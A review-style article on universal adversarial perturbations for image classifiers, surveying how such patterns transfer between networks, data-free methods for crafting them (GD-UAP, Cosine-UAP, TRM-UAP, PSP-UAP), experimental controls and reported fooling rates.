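# Universal Adversarial Perturbations Made Without Data, Without Training or for Another Task

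## Universal perturbations, transfer and the question they raise

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a neural network's output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a photograph as a grid of brightness values and return a label. The perturbation is a second grid of small numbers that an attacker adds to the first. The altered photograph usually looks the same to a person, or nearly so. Most adversarial perturbations are made for one image, so the attacker needs a new one for each image. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is one fixed pattern that changes the output on a large share of inputs, including inputs not used to make it.

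Perturbations also carry over between networks. An attacker can compute a perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and try it on another, the target. If the target's output changes as well, the perturbation has transferred. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) first reported this. It found that a fairly large fraction of altered images also misled networks with a different number of layers or different starting weights, and even networks trained on an entirely separate set of images.

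Transfer matters for security because an attacker who cannot inspect a system may still be able to attack it through a stand-in. Researchers also often cite transfer as evidence that separately trained networks learn the same things. But some universal perturbations made without training images, or even without a trained network, still transfer, and others disturb networks that perform a quite different task. What networks learn in training may therefore explain only part of the transfer. The rest may come from how engineers design these networks, or from how strongly any such network reacts to certain simple disturbances.

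Experiments on this question report two quantities, the perturbation budget and the fooling rate. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the attacker may make, usually per pixel. Digital images commonly store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so a budget of 10/255 lets each value move up or down by at most ten levels. According to *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), this is a popular choice for universal perturbations. The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. If the target's label changes for 110 of 200 photographs, the fooling rate is 55%. The original label need not be correct, so a photograph of a husky still counts as fooled if the network first labels it a wolf and then, with the perturbation added, labels it correctly.

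*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) gives the same name to a conditional figure: among the perturbed images that fool the surrogate, the share that also fool the target. If the pattern fooled the surrogate on 160 of the 200 photographs, and the target on 100 of those 160, this rate would be 62.5%. The fooling rates below follow the earlier definition.

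### The original result

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which appeared at a computer-vision conference in 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that such patterns exist for the leading image classifiers of the time. They looked for a pattern v, no larger than a budget ξ, such that k(x + v) differs from k(x) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images, where k(x) is the label a network gives to image x.

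Their procedure starts from an empty pattern, v = 0, and goes through a set of images one by one. It skips any image whose label v already changes. For each of the others, it computes the smallest extra change that would move the image, with v added, across the network's decision boundary, the border in the space of images where the label switches. It adds this change to v and trims v back to the budget. It keeps going through the set until v fools the network on the desired share of the images.

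The set held 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection with a thousand classes, so about ten per class. With changes limited to ten brightness levels, the patterns fooled their own networks on between 77.8% (VGG-19) and 93.7% (VGG-F) of 50,000 other ImageNet photographs. For the network GoogLeNet, a pattern made from only 500 images, fewer than there are classes, still fooled it on more than 30% of unseen photographs. Shuffling the order of the images produced a different pattern each time, nearly at right angles to the others, so each network has more than one such pattern.

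The team then tested transfer by computing one pattern for each of six networks and trying it on the other five. The pattern from VGG-19 was among the best, fooling the other networks on between 53.6% of images (GoogLeNet) and 73.5% (VGG-16). GoogLeNet's own pattern fooled the others on between 39.2% and 46.2%. The four highest rates came from transfer in both directions between two pairs of closely related networks, VGG-16 with VGG-19 and CaffeNet with VGG-F.

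Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained this universality geometrically. For each of many images, they computed the shortest path to CaffeNet's decision boundary, and found that the directions of these paths lie mostly in a small subspace. A random pattern from such a subspace, with 100 dimensions, fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random pattern of the same size from the whole space. This explains well why one pattern works on many images, but not why a second network's boundaries should be oriented similarly. All six networks were convolutional and had learned the same thousand classes from the same photographs, so the transfer figures cannot separate the effect of shared training from that of shared convolutional design.

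### Three explanations of transfer

The most widely held explanation is that the networks share learned features, which are patterns that a network responds to because training shaped its weights. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known version of this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argued that image collections contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Two networks that learn from the same kind of data will probably learn similar non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses them for one network will reverse them for the other. To test this, they perturbed images using a ResNet-50, labelled each image with the wrong class that its perturbation was made to produce, and trained five architectures on the results. The ResNet-50's perturbations transferred most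 often to the architectures that, after this training, were most accurate on ordinary photographs. The theory predicts this correlation, though it is based on five data points. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability may have other causes.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) refines this idea. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and the paper attributes transfer to two networks having the same pattern of overlap. Among networks trained from different random seeds, attacks transferred 98% of the time when correlations in the data linked all the features, 33% when they linked features only within pairs, and 5% when there were no correlations. Transfer was common only when the data fixed how the features were arranged.

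A second explanation is architectural inductive bias, a tendency that a network's structure gives it whatever data it is trained on. Convolutional networks are the clearest case. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over the whole image, and when its input is a regular wave, such as evenly spaced stripes, its output is the same wave, made stronger or weaker. *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) analyzes a stack of such layers with no nonlinear steps between them, assuming that the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the image's edges. It proves that the input direction that disturbs the output most can always be a single wave, and that the filters affect only which wave it is. Real networks are nonlinear, so the proof is only a guide to them. But when Tsuzuku and Sato tested waves of every frequency on trained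 networks, most convolutional ones had frequencies at which many labels changed, while a multilayer perceptron, which has no sliding filter, mostly had none. The datasets were the same, which suggests that the difference comes from the structure.

Attacks transfer less well between models with different architectures, as expected if architecture matters. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image, using a ResNet-50 to compute them and a budget of 16/255. A plain iterative attack made the ResNet-50 itself misclassify 99.6% of images, VGG-16 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches instead of passing it through a stack of sliding filters, only 7.5%. Better attacks narrow the gap, and one of them reached 46.3% on the transformer. For universal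 perturbations, *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four models that plan routes for self-driving cars and found almost no transfer between design families and partial transfer within one. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise found much stronger transfer within the ResNet family than from ResNets to other architectures.

Such results do not settle much, however, because networks of similar design may also learn similar features, so the family pattern fits both explanations. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) interprets the strong transfer between closely related networks as a sign that surrogate and target have learned very similar feature extractors. Separating the two explanations requires keeping the architecture and removing the learning, or the reverse.

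The third explanation, generic input sensitivity, requires neither a common design nor common features. Input sensitivity is how strongly a network's output changes when its input moves in a given direction, and a network with enough input values will be very sensitive in some directions. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained the arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights w, changes by w·η when a perturbation η is added. If η moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and the weights have average size m, the total change is εmn. Since ε stays fixed as n grows, many invisible changes can add up to a large one in a large image. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If all weights have size m and each input moves up or down by ε at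 random, the typical change is only εm√n. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, so the aligned perturbation changes the sum about 388 times as much as the random one.

This explains vulnerability persuasively but leaves a gap in explaining transfer. If each network's sensitive directions were unrelated to those of other networks, a pattern aligned with the surrogate's directions would be little better than noise for the target. Goodfellow and colleagues filled the gap with two arguments. One is that a perturbation need only point roughly along the target's gradient, so it fairly often works by chance. The other is that networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, which is the first explanation above. In support of the second argument, they showed that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same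 wrong label 84.6% of the time. Sensitivity alone does not explain this agreement. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenged the linear mechanism itself. It measured how often a network's response changes slope between an image and its adversarial version, and found more of these breaks along the adversarial direction than along random ones, where the theory expects none. This seems to rule out the strict version of the theory, but the looser idea that many small changes add up can still hold if the response is not perfectly linear.

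Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, add a caution about each of the two rival explanations. At a budget of 16/255, an untargeted attack may succeed because it spoils the image for every network, which is not evidence of common directions, so their main tests use 4/255. A common architecture does not guarantee transfer either, because training can override much of its effect. Perturbations transferred poorly between two networks of the same design when only one had been adversarially trained, and better between two adversarially trained networks of different designs.

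### Why low-level features do not count as unlearned

Even if transfer comes from low-level features, it can still depend on learning, because networks learn those features too. A low-level feature is a simple pattern, such as an edge or a texture, that a network detects in its early layers. The filters in these layers start as random numbers, and training turns some of them into detectors of edges, stripes and patches of colour. Different training gives different filters. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples, its weights became visibly more localised than those of an ordinary classifier.

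A small experiment by Tsuzuku and Sato shows what training and structure each contribute. They trained convolutional layers with filters of 3 by 3 pixels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave, using four different waves in turn. Training made each layer respond most around its own wave. Each layer also responded to waves of similar frequency, which is an effect of structure, because such small filters can hardly tell those waves apart.

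A perturbation that works by disrupting edge detectors may therefore transfer because both networks learned edge detectors. The networks would still share learned features, but simple ones that they could learn from almost any collection of photographs. This would count against the claim that transfer reveals shared concepts such as fur or wheels, but it would not show that architecture alone explains transfer. Showing that requires an experiment that removes the training, and a perturbation's resemblance to stripes or texture is not a substitute.

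### What each design takes away

Researchers have made universal perturbations under four kinds of restriction, each of which removes some possible causes of transfer and leaves others. Data-free methods use no images from the target's training distribution, but they usually start from a surrogate that was trained on such images. A common method is to search for a pattern that makes the surrogate's layers respond as strongly as possible. Model-free patterns are computed from a formula, without gradients from any network. An untrained surrogate still has its random starting weights. In cross-task transfer, the surrogate and target perform different tasks, as when the surrogate classifies objects and the target locates them. "Shared pretraining" in the table means that the surrogate and target were trained on the same large dataset, usually ImageNet, at least in a first stage.

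| Design | Training images | Trained surrogate weights | Trained target weights | Shared pretraining | Shared task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free, trained surrogate | Removed as direct input; their trace remains in the surrogate | Left | Left | Usually left | Usually left |
| Model-free pattern | Removed, unless used to tune the formula | Removed | Left | Removed | Removed |
| Untrained surrogate | Removed in some versions, left in others | Removed | Left | Removed | Removed |
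| Cross-task transfer | Often left | Left | Left | Often left | Removed |

The entries describe each design in its pure form, but actual studies often depart from it. The waves of Tsuzuku and Sato are a good example of a model-free pattern, since two whole numbers specify the frequency and a formula gives the rest. But they chose the frequency by trying every one on trained networks and keeping the one that fooled the networks most, so the choice reflects some knowledge of what trained networks react to. Cross-task studies have a similar problem, because many object detectors are built on a network first trained to classify ImageNet.

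The target network is trained in almost every case, because a fooling rate means little for a network whose labels were meaningless to begin with. Even a pattern generated from a formula, with no surrogate, is therefore tested on a target with learned filters. If the pattern fools many targets, one possible reason is that they all have the same architecture, and another is that they all learned similar low-level features, which the formula happens to excite. Designs that remove learning from the surrogate can show that the surrogate's learning was unnecessary, but not how much the target's learning contributed.

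### Three controls

The simplest control for a fooling rate is random noise of equal size, because any disturbance will change a few labels. In the original study, random noise fooled CaffeNet on 10% of images, while the universal perturbation of the same overall size fooled it on 85%. Tsuzuku and Sato found that noise fooled four ImageNet networks on between 8.2% and 11.5% of images at 10/255, and on up to 19.7% at 20/255. The rate can be much higher on smaller images. Noise at 10/255 changed 26.4% of one network's labels on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and noise at 30/255 changed 55.8% of the same type of network's labels on handwritten digits. Noise drawn uniformly between −10 and +10 stays within the same per-pixel limit as a pattern that is −10 or +10 everywhere, but has only a third of its energy. Random signs at full strength would be a fairer comparison.

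Even then, the noise and the perturbation differ in more than design. Independent noise spreads its energy evenly over fine and coarse detail, whereas the universal perturbations of 2016, as Tsuzuku and Sato showed, concentrate theirs on particular frequencies, and networks are sensitive to those frequencies. A stricter control is therefore noise with the same frequency content as the perturbation but scrambled structure. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position (its phase). Keeping every strength but drawing the phases at random produces noise with the same balance of fine and coarse detail but none of the original shapes. If this noise fools the target as often as the perturbation did, the frequencies were enough, but if it does much worse, the arrangement mattered.

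Scrambling the phases pushes some pixels over the perturbation limit, and shrinking the whole pattern to fit makes it weaker than the original. For a single wave the control is useless, because changing the phase only moves the same stripes sideways. Published versions are often cruder. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models with random noise confined to low or high frequencies, and found that both disrupted the models about as much as full-range noise. This controls for the frequency band, but not for the exact spectrum of a given perturbation.

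In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. They used this control to check that any loss of accuracy in people, who saw each image for about a fifteenth of a second, did not come from lower image quality in general. The control suits perturbations made for one image but may mislead with universal ones, which could keep their local structure when moved or flipped. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) found that universal perturbations still work after a shift, while per-image perturbations fall to chance level once they move by more than eight pixels.

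The last control compares the perturbation from the trained surrogate with one computed on a network of the same architecture with shuffled or random weights. Shuffling the weights within each layer keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement, while drawing new ones discards both. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) used a similar control to test saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on. It randomised a network's weights, either step by step through the layers or in one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), some popular methods failed because they were essentially edge detectors, and drew much the same outline of a bird whatever the network had learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a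 similar failure.

In an invented example, the perturbation from the trained surrogate fools the target on 60% of images, the one from the surrogate with random weights on 45%, and noise of equal size on 10%. The surrogate's training would account for 15 of the 50 points by which the first perturbation beats noise. The other 35 could not automatically be attributed to architecture, because the target still has its trained weights and may be reacting to a crude pattern through its learned filters. If the perturbation from the random-weight surrogate failed to fool the target, the result would be even harder to interpret. Signals can die out or explode in a network with badly scaled random weights, and the search for a perturbation may then fail for reasons unrelated to features.

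## Perturbations optimised on trained networks without images

Of the four designs, data-free methods with a trained surrogate restrict the attacker least, because they remove only the photographs. The attacker has the weights of a network that someone else trained and must find a pattern that will mislead it on photographs the attacker has never seen. The procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues does not work here, because each step needs an image whose label it can change. A data-free attack therefore needs a goal that involves neither labels nor photographs.

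### Exciting every layer at once

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, found such a goal in the layers between the input and the label. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at each place in the image. If a pattern sets off many filters everywhere, whatever the photograph contains, the next layer receives a large share of false responses and adds more of its own. By the last layer, the photograph may no longer decide the label. Mopuri and Garg therefore searched for a pattern v that makes every layer respond as strongly as possible when the network receives v alone. Their program minimises

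Loss(v) = −log( m₁(v) × m₂(v) × … × m_K(v) ),

where K is the number of convolutional layers and mᵢ(v) is the average output of layer i after the ReLU, the step that replaces negative values with zero. The budget is 10/255.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the idea and changed the measure. Their method, GD-UAP, replaces each average with a norm, the square root of the sum of the squared outputs:

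Loss(v) = −( log ‖l₁(v)‖ + log ‖l₂(v)‖ + … + log ‖l_K(v)‖ ).

Here lᵢ(v) is the whole output of layer i. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the two losses otherwise have the same form. The norm squares each response, which gives strong responses more weight. When both versions used training photographs, the norm raised the fooling rate by an average of 3.2 points across three networks.

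GD-UAP starts with a pattern v of random noise between −10 and +10 and keeps the surrogate's weights fixed throughout. At each step, the program feeds v to the network and computes the norm of each convolutional layer's output. It then works backwards through the network to find whether raising or lowering each pixel slightly would reduce the loss, moves all the pixels a little in the better direction, and cuts back any that have passed the limit. Because the loss uses the logarithm of each norm, each layer counts by its relative growth. If one layer has a norm of 2 and another a norm of 200, adding 1 to the first lowers the loss by 0.41, while adding 1 to the second lowers it by only 0.005. The search therefore gains little from increasing one layer's already large norm and neglecting layers with small ones. After many steps, most pixels sit at the limit and further updates have almost no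 effect. Once the share of such pixels stops growing, the program halves the whole pattern, which preserves its shape and allows further updates to change it.

A pattern that strongly activates the network on its own may have much less effect when added to a photograph, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255. GD-UAP therefore has a variant that adds v to random noise with the same average brightness and range as the training images. This "range prior" raised the fooling rate by an average of about 12 percentage points across six networks.

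Patterns from both methods also fool networks they were not optimised on. Fast Feature Fool's patterns fooled the networks they were optimised on for 43.6% (VGG-19) to 81.6% (VGG-F) of ImageNet photographs, and four other networks for an average of 41.3%. GD-UAP with the range prior reached 69.2% on the networks used for optimisation and 45.1% on others. Random noise within the same limit fooled the six networks for 8.4% to 12.9% of photographs, so most of the effect comes from the structure of the patterns.

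Some of the individual rates are odd if each pattern is specific to the network it was optimised on. Fast Feature Fool's pattern from VGG-16 fooled VGG-F on 46.5% of photographs, about as many as it fooled on VGG-16 itself (47.1%). GD-UAP's pattern from ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-152 on 37.3%, while patterns from the much shallower CaffeNet and VGG-F fooled it on 38.6% and 40.7%. The target's general sensitivity seems to matter at least as much as its match with the surrogate. For ResNet-152, however, the main explanation is probably the simpler one that the search went badly on so deep a network, since several later data-free methods fool ResNet-152 with its own patterns on between 65% and 86% of photographs.

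If a network were perfectly linear, a pattern v optimised without photographs would have to work on them too, because it would cause the same change in the output with or without a photograph underneath. Mopuri and colleagues compared these two changes at the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and found that they differ in size but are strongly correlated. Making the network respond more to v alone therefore tends to make v more disruptive on a photograph, though the loss does not guarantee this.

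### The same method on segmentation and depth networks

Because the loss contains no labels, it also applies to networks that do not classify images. Mopuri and colleagues used GD-UAP on four segmentation networks, which assign each pixel to one of 20 kinds of object or to the background, and on two networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. In each experiment, they made the perturbation on the network it attacked.

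The usual score for segmentation is the average overlap between the predicted and the true regions. Perturbations made with the range prior lowered it from 46.2% to 10.4% for the weakest network, based on AlexNet, and from 74.9% to 58.7% for the strongest, based on ResNet-101. Random noise never lowered it by more than about 1.5 points. To compare tasks, Mopuri and colleagues defined a generalised fooling rate. They treated the network's output on the clean image as the correct answer and measured how far the score on the perturbed image fell short of perfect. Even without the range prior, this rate was 80.2% for the AlexNet-based network and 37.1% for the ResNet-based one, against 14.3% and 8.8% for noise.

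Depth accuracy was measured as the share of pixels whose estimate falls within a standard tolerance of the true distance. The version built on ResNet-50 scored 82.9% on clean images, 82.7% with noise, 68.8% with a pattern made without the range prior and 46.0% with one made with it. Predicting the average depth of the training images everywhere would have scored 63.8%. The version built on VGG lost less accuracy, falling from 80.3% to 65.8%.

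These results establish that the method generalises across tasks, but not that a single perturbation does, because no pattern made on a classifier was tried on a depth network or the reverse. On transfer, they show only that convolutional networks trained for very different tasks all have directions in which a small input excites every layer, and that a search can find these directions without using information about the task.

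### Targets trained on other photographs

Mopuri and Garg also tested whether leaving out the images makes a pattern less dependent on them. They made patterns on networks trained on ImageNet and tried them on networks of the same or a similar architecture trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs of scenes in 205 categories. The fooling rate changed by 4.0 points for VGG-16 and 6.1 for GoogLeNet. The patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, made with ImageNet photographs, changed by 18.9 and 24.5 points. Their original rates were higher, but they also changed more in relative terms. For VGG-16, the change was about 24% of the original rate, against 8% for the data-free pattern. CaffeNet's data-free pattern changed by 18.6 points, which Mopuri and Garg attribute to a slight difference in design, because the network trained on Places-205 was an AlexNet.

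This is perhaps the most suggestive result from the early data-free work. The surrogate and target networks were trained on different images and different classes, yet the perturbation remained almost as effective on the target. Both had the same architecture and the low-level features that networks learn from almost any collection of photographs. The result is evidence against transfer through features specific to ImageNet's classes, but it does not bear on the other two possibilities.

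GD-UAP's patterns transferred less well in a later test. In *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on one of three other collections: the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, the objects of Caltech-101 or a private set of insurance documents and photographs. GD-UAP's patterns fooled these networks on only 17.2% to 24.2% of images, even though one would expect networks that started from ImageNet weights to share more with the surrogate than a Places-trained network does. CIFAR-10 itself may explain some of the shortfall, because it has only ten classes, which gives a disturbed image fewer other labels to fall into, and its pictures become very blurred when enlarged to the size these networks need. Huan and colleagues give no fooling rates for noise, so it is also unclear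 how much of the 17% to 24% any disturbance would have achieved. Still, one can't count on the near-perfect transfer from ImageNet to Places-205 extending to other data.

### Substitutes for the missing photographs

GD-UAP's random noise is a poor stand-in for a photograph, and most of the later methods try to find a better one.

Mopuri, Uppala and Babu proposed class impressions in 2018. The method, as described in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (Hashemi, Bär and colleagues, 2020), optimises an input until the surrogate assigns it to a chosen class, and repeats this to collect several images for every class. It then trains a generator network to produce perturbations that mislead the surrogate on these images. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 47.2% of photographs and VGG-19 on 48.8%. The figures were 19.2% and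 17.2% for Fast Feature Fool, and 47.0% and 45.5% for the original method, which uses real photographs. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-152 as the target, the original method did better than class impressions, at 63.4% against 45.3%.

Class impressions are data-free only in a formal sense, because they are images generated from what the surrogate learned about each class. They can replace photographs, which is a good reason to think that the weights retain much of what such an attack needs from the training set.

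Another substitute is a proxy dataset, a set of real photographs unrelated to the surrogate's training. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020), Zhang, Benz and colleagues used one to make targeted universal perturbations, which push every image towards one chosen class, such as "sea lion". Their analysis of network outputs suggested that the perturbation largely determines the result and the photograph acts as noise. If so, almost any photographs should work, and they report that proxy images gave results comparable to those of methods that use the original training data.

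Ordinary untargeted perturbations were harder. When Mopuri and Garg ran the original procedure on an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet with 10,000 photographs from Places-205, the resulting perturbation fooled the network on 28.2% of images, compared with 56.4% for Fast Feature Fool, which uses no photographs. With Gaussian noise in place of the photographs, the procedure reached only 10.6%, no better than adding noise directly.

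The fault lay largely in the procedure. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, presented a different loss in 2021 under the name Cosine-UAP. Let z(x) be the list of scores that the network computes for its thousand classes before it picks the highest. Cosine-UAP minimises

Loss(v) = z(x) · z(x + v) / ( ‖z(x)‖ × ‖z(x + v)‖ ),

the cosine of the angle between the scores with and without the perturbation. The loss is 1 when the two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge. It needs no correct label, so x can be anything. With Gaussian noise as x, Cosine-UAP fooled GoogLeNet on 48.7% of photographs, nearly five times the rate of the original procedure.

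Since x can be anything, the method can be used to compare kinds of artificial image. Averaged over five networks, each attacked with its own pattern, uniform noise gave a fooling rate of 61.4%, flat single-colour images 62.1% and Gaussian noise 67.9%. Jigsaw images, which are mosaics of smooth coloured patches, gave 79.4% when the patches had a fixed size and 84.1% when the size varied. The mosaics show no objects and resemble photographs only in crude statistics, in that neighbouring pixels are mostly alike and there is detail at several scales. Even so, they reached 87.6% on GoogLeNet, close to the 90.5% that the same loss achieved with ImageNet photographs. The exception was ResNet-152, the deepest network, where mosaics reached only 65.4%, against 90.2% for photographs.

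Photographs apparently need to supply little information. With 32 photographs, augmented by rotation, cropping and flipping, Cosine-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 93.5% of images, compared with 97.4% for the full training set. Using photographs from a single class lowered the fooling rate only slightly compared with using all classes. The surrogate's trained weights must therefore supply most of the information.

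The jigsaw pattern made on VGG-16 worked less well on other networks, fooling VGG-19 on 76.8% of photographs and ResNet-152 on only 38.4%. Resizing the pattern at random during the search raised the ResNet-152 rate to 44.3% but lowered the VGG-16 rate by three percentage points.

### Aiming at the early layers

Other methods improve on GD-UAP by choosing which layers to disturb. The usual argument is that most networks share low-level features, while later layers specialise.

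Hashemi and colleagues measured this resemblance by averaging the feature maps in each of the first six layers of several ImageNet classifiers and comparing the averages with those of VGG-16, on a scale where 1 means identical. In the first layer, ResNet-152 scored 0.57 and VGG-19 scored 0.94. By the sixth, their scores had fallen to 0.01 and 0.60. These figures fit the argument, but the average output of a first layer usually still resembles the input photograph, and this could be true of random filters too. Without an untrained network for comparison, the similarity may be only weak evidence that the networks learned similar features.

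They then trained a generator on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, so their method is not data-free. The loss combines a term that rewards wrong labels, and so depends on the whole network, with Fast Feature Fool's term for the first layer only. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the patterns fooled VGG-16 on 86.2% of photographs, compared with 70.5% for the earlier generator method they built on. On the surrogates, the label term alone gave an average fooling rate of 84.7%, and the best mixture of the two terms gave 91.3%. The first-layer term alone gave 7.0%, which is no better than noise.

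TRM-UAP, a data-free method of 2023, takes in more layers. Liu, Feng and colleagues, in *TRM-UAP*, pointed out that GD-UAP considers only the positive outputs of each layer, the ones that pass the ReLU. An output of −0.01 becomes zero, and the search then receives no signal that a tiny push would bring it to life. TRM-UAP therefore looks at the outputs before the ReLU and splits those of layer i into a positive part Pᵢ and a negative part Nᵢ. It maximises

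( log ‖P₁‖ + … + log ‖P_a‖ ) − α × ( log ‖N₁‖ + … + log ‖N_b‖ ).

If α is 1 and the cut-offs a and b are equal, this is the logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative activation, summed over the layers up to the cut-off. Shrinking the negative part moves slightly negative outputs above zero, where the positive term can enlarge them. The perturbation is added to noise and jigsaw mosaics that become more complex as the search proceeds. Including the negative part raised the fooling rate by roughly 8 to 18 points on ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet.

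"Early layers" only loosely describes what the cut-offs keep. For the positive part, Liu and colleagues kept 30% of the layers in ResNet-152, 60% in GoogLeNet, 80% in the two VGG networks and all of them in AlexNet. They concluded that shallow layers are better for transfer, but when they varied the cut-offs, they measured only how well each pattern fooled its own surrogate. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the strength of the attack, while the claim about transfer remains a plausible guess.

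Comparisons between these methods also depend heavily on who runs them. GD-UAP fooled VGG-16 on 63.1% of photographs in the original experiments and on 90.0% when Liu and colleagues reproduced it with their own set-up. For GoogLeNet, the rate fell from 71.4% to 45.9%. TRM-UAP averaged 86.4% on its own surrogates, against 84.1% for Cosine-UAP, a small lead compared with these differences.

If perturbations transfer because networks share early features, they should transfer less well to a network whose early layers are not learned. Mopuri and colleagues tested a hybrid network that has trained layers after a scattering transform, a set of filters fixed by a formula. GD-UAP's pattern from VGG-13, made with the range prior, fooled the hybrid on 31.0% of photographs and an ordinary ResNet-18 on 39.1%. The pattern from ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid on 27.8% and VGG-13 on 44.7%. Both patterns transferred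 to the hybrid, but less well than to the ordinary network. These results are hard to interpret because the fixed filters are small oriented waves much like the edge detectors that networks learn, and the later layers were still trained on ImageNet. The scattering transform is also designed to damp small changes in the input, which would lower the fooling rate for reasons unrelated to learning.

### PSP-UAP

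Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, took their substitute images from the perturbation itself. They noticed that DenseNet-121 labelled one half-finished perturbation "safe" (the kind with a lock), but labelled pieces cut from it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". They took this as a sign that the perturbation contains varied semantic content, meaning content the network associates with particular kinds of object, and built their method, PSP-UAP, on that idea.

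In each round of the search, the program adds new random noise to the current pattern v, cuts ten random regions out of the sum and enlarges each to full size to make ten pseudo-images. It adds v to each pseudo-image and applies a random transformation: a rotation of up to six degrees, a change of scale by a factor between 0.8 and 4, or a shuffle of the four quarters. It then measures the activation norms across the convolutional layers and adjusts v to increase them, much as GD-UAP does. It also limits and rescales v as before. Each change to v also changes the pseudo-images made in the next round.

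The program gives more weight to pseudo-images that v has hardly affected so far. For each pseudo-image, it compares the surrogate's class probabilities with and without v using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The weight is the inverse of this divergence, so a pseudo-image with a divergence of 4 gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a divergence of 0.5 gets a weight of 2.

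Lee and colleagues tested the parts separately with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Pseudo-images cut from the pattern gave higher fooling rates than random noise, and both the weights and the transformations raised them further. The transformations helped only with the pseudo-images, and made the results worse when applied to plain noise in GD-UAP and TRM-UAP.

The table compares PSP-UAP with TRM-UAP and with SGA-UAP, a strong 2023 method that uses ImageNet photographs. Each entry is the mean fooling rate on the four networks other than the surrogate, at a budget of 10/255, calculated from the individual rates that Lee and colleagues report.

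| Surrogate | PSP-UAP (no images) | TRM-UAP (no images) | SGA-UAP (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 66.5% | 44.3% | 53.2% |
| VGG-16 | 70.5% | 63.1% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 67.4% | 57.4% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.7% | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 70.1% | 69.6% | 71.8% |

With ResNet-152, PSP-UAP beats the method that has the photographs by more than eight points. GoogLeNet is the exception, where SGA-UAP stays ahead and PSP-UAP hardly improves on TRM-UAP. (The TRM-UAP column follows Lee and colleagues in treating the rows of the original results as surrogates. The caption in Liu and colleagues' own paper has surrogates and targets the other way round.)

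On the surrogates themselves, however, SGA-UAP fooled all five networks more often than PSP-UAP did, with 94.0% against 85.7% on ResNet-152. Photographs therefore help, but much of the benefit seems to come from fitting the pattern to peculiarities of one network that other networks don't share. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), who also use photographs, address this weakness in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. They argue that keeping the surrogate's weights and training set fixed limits how well a pattern generalises, so their method keeps changing both during the search.

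All the networks in the table are convolutional, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns transfer poorly to vision transformers.

### Early layers or semantic content?

TRM-UAP and PSP-UAP both improved transfer, but for different proposed reasons. Liu and colleagues attribute TRM-UAP's improvement to generic features in the early layers, which would fit an account of transfer based on low-level features, or perhaps on architecture. Lee and colleagues attribute PSP-UAP's improvement to semantic content, which would fit the view that networks share richer learned features.

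The second explanation has weaker support. A classifier with a thousand labels must assign one to any input, even a patch of texture, so the label "brain coral" on a crop does not show that the crop contains anything coral-like beyond a wrinkled surface. Enlarging a crop also makes its texture coarser, so the pseudo-images vary in scale. The same variation made jigsaw mosaics much better than noise, although mosaics of coloured patches have no semantic content. Scrambling the phases of the crops before using them would test the explanation. If the gain survived, semantic content would not be the reason for it.

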